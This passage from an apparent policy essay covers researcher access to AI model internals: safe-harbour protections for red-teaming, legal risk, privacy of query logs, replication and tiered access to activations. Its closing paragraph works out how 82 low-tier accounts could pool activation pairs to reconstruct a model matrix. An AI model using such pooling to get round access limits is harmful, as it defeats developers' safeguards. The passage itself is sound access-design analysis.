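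*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues in March 2024, proposed a remedy for wrongful bans. It asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who test models in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts. Independent organisations such as universities could vouch for researchers in advance, or developers could let an outside body review appeals. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts used for public-interest research.

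By August 2024 the proposal had made limited progress. Of the six developers that Harrington and Vermeulen examined, only OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly protected good-faith research into security flaws. It was unclear whether any developer protected research into other safety problems, such as harmful answers. Longpre and others were still asking for legal protection in their 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*.

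Anthropic's cybersecurity programme now gives approved researchers some of the practical benefits of a safe harbour, because the company's safeguards interrupt them less often. But researchers need permission first, and Anthropic can withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Under a safe harbour, they could start without permission and rely on having acted in good faith.

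The legal risk in the United States has also decreased. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court held that people with legitimate access to a database do not break the main federal anti-hacking law just by using that access for an improper purpose. The Justice Department has said it will not use that law to prosecute good-faith security research. Losing an account is therefore probably a more immediate threat to most researchers than legal action.

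A safe harbour could conflict with a rule of one account per person. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, a US court ruled that researchers could create fictitious accounts to test online services for discrimination without violating the anti-hacking law. Some audits require such accounts, because a researcher has to appear as two kinds of user to tell whether a service treats them differently. Someone might similarly want to check that a developer gives its critics the same activations as everyone else. An independent body could register the second account and count queries from both accounts towards one limit, without telling the developer which account belonged to the auditor.

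### Unpublished ideas in the query logs

A developer that keeps logs to detect collusion can see which prompts and layers researchers choose, and so what they are working on. Its own staff may be studying the same problem. Anthropic requires members of its cybersecurity programme to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. It is also preparing a service that would let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control.

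Other researchers may also be able to infer a team's queries. Hsu, Roth and Ullman (2012), in *Differential Privacy for the Analyst via Private Equilibrium Computation*, studied this problem for competing market researchers who query the same consumer database. Cynthia Dwork, Moni Naor and Salil Vadhan had shown that a system must take earlier queries into account to answer very large numbers of them accurately. Its later answers may then reveal what rivals asked. Hsu, Roth and Ullman's method hid the queries from any single rival, but not from rivals who colluded or from one rival with several accounts.

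Hsu and colleagues closed that gap by treating the problem as a game. The system collects all the analysts' questions in one batch. One player proposes an artificial database, and the other picks questions that the database answers badly. After many rounds, the first player's combined proposals form a database that answers nearly all the questions well, and every analyst receives it. The system answers the few remaining questions separately, with added noise. The second player must spread its choices over many questions, and the first draws its proposals partly at random, so changing one question hardly changes what the other analysts see.

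The table shows how the error shrinks as the number of records, n, grows, for questions about what fraction of the records has some property. The percentages leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they are useful only for comparing the methods.

| What the method hides | Error shrinks with | For a million records |
|---|---|---|
| All other analysts' questions, from one analyst acting alone | n^(1/4) | 3.2% |
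| One question, from all other analysts together | n^(1/2) | 0.1% |
| All of one analyst's questions, from all others together | n^(1/3) | 1% |
| One question, from all others together, when questions arrive one at a time | n^(2/5) | 0.4% |

The first row shows the earlier method. The method in the last row requires researchers to fix their sequence of questions in advance, which excludes those who choose each experiment after seeing the previous result.

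This method would not solve the main problem, because the operator still receives every question. It also does not transfer directly to activations, which are not fractions of a set of records. A developer could still use more ordinary methods to hide one team's queries from another. It could reserve each team's allowance in advance, so that nobody's request fails because of what others have asked. It should also deduct each answer from a team's own allowance even if another team has already received it, although the answer counts only once towards the shared total. Otherwise, a researcher could find out what rivals had requested by checking which requests did not reduce their own team's allowance.

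### Checking results without sharing data

Rules against pooling make results harder to check. Under the EU scheme, for example, a second team that wanted to repeat an analysis would need its own approval, which could take another 16 weeks.

A developer could make replication easier for studies of activations by giving the second team the same vectors as the first. This would use none of the shared budget, although one more laboratory would have a copy that someone could steal. The developer could also give reviewers temporary accounts that can only repeat the queries listed in the paper.

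This requires the developer to keep the old model or store its answers. In 2023 Bucknall and Trager recommended keeping versions stable and available, and a year later Harrington and Vermeulen found that most developers did not do enough to do this. The second team would also have to trust the developer to return the original numbers, unless the first team had published a cryptographic fingerprint of its data, a short code that changes if any number does. The fingerprint would match only if the developer used the same coordinates for both teams instead of giving each account its own secret ones.

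A second team can repeat the first team's queries to check whether the first team analysed its data correctly. To find out whether the result holds for other prompts, the second team needs new activations and its own access allowance.

### Matching the checks to the access

Many studies do not need internal access, so researchers should not have to pass checks designed for it to do them. Bucknall and Trager found in 2023 that sending prompts and reading the answers was enough for many evaluations, though interpretability research often required reading and changing a model's internals.

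Even researchers who need internals could start with less access. While Anthropic reviews applications for its higher cybersecurity tiers, it gives some applicants a lower tier. A developer could similarly give researchers 100 activations after an identity check and 1,000 after full vetting. A student could then test whether an idea was worth pursuing before the university finished its paperwork.

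If each newcomer were allowed 100 input–output pairs, 82 of them could together collect the 8,192 pairs needed to solve for a large matrix. The developer could prevent this by giving all newcomers activations from the same point in the model. Newcomers could then train a probe, but would need full vetting to study how the matrix transforms its inputs.
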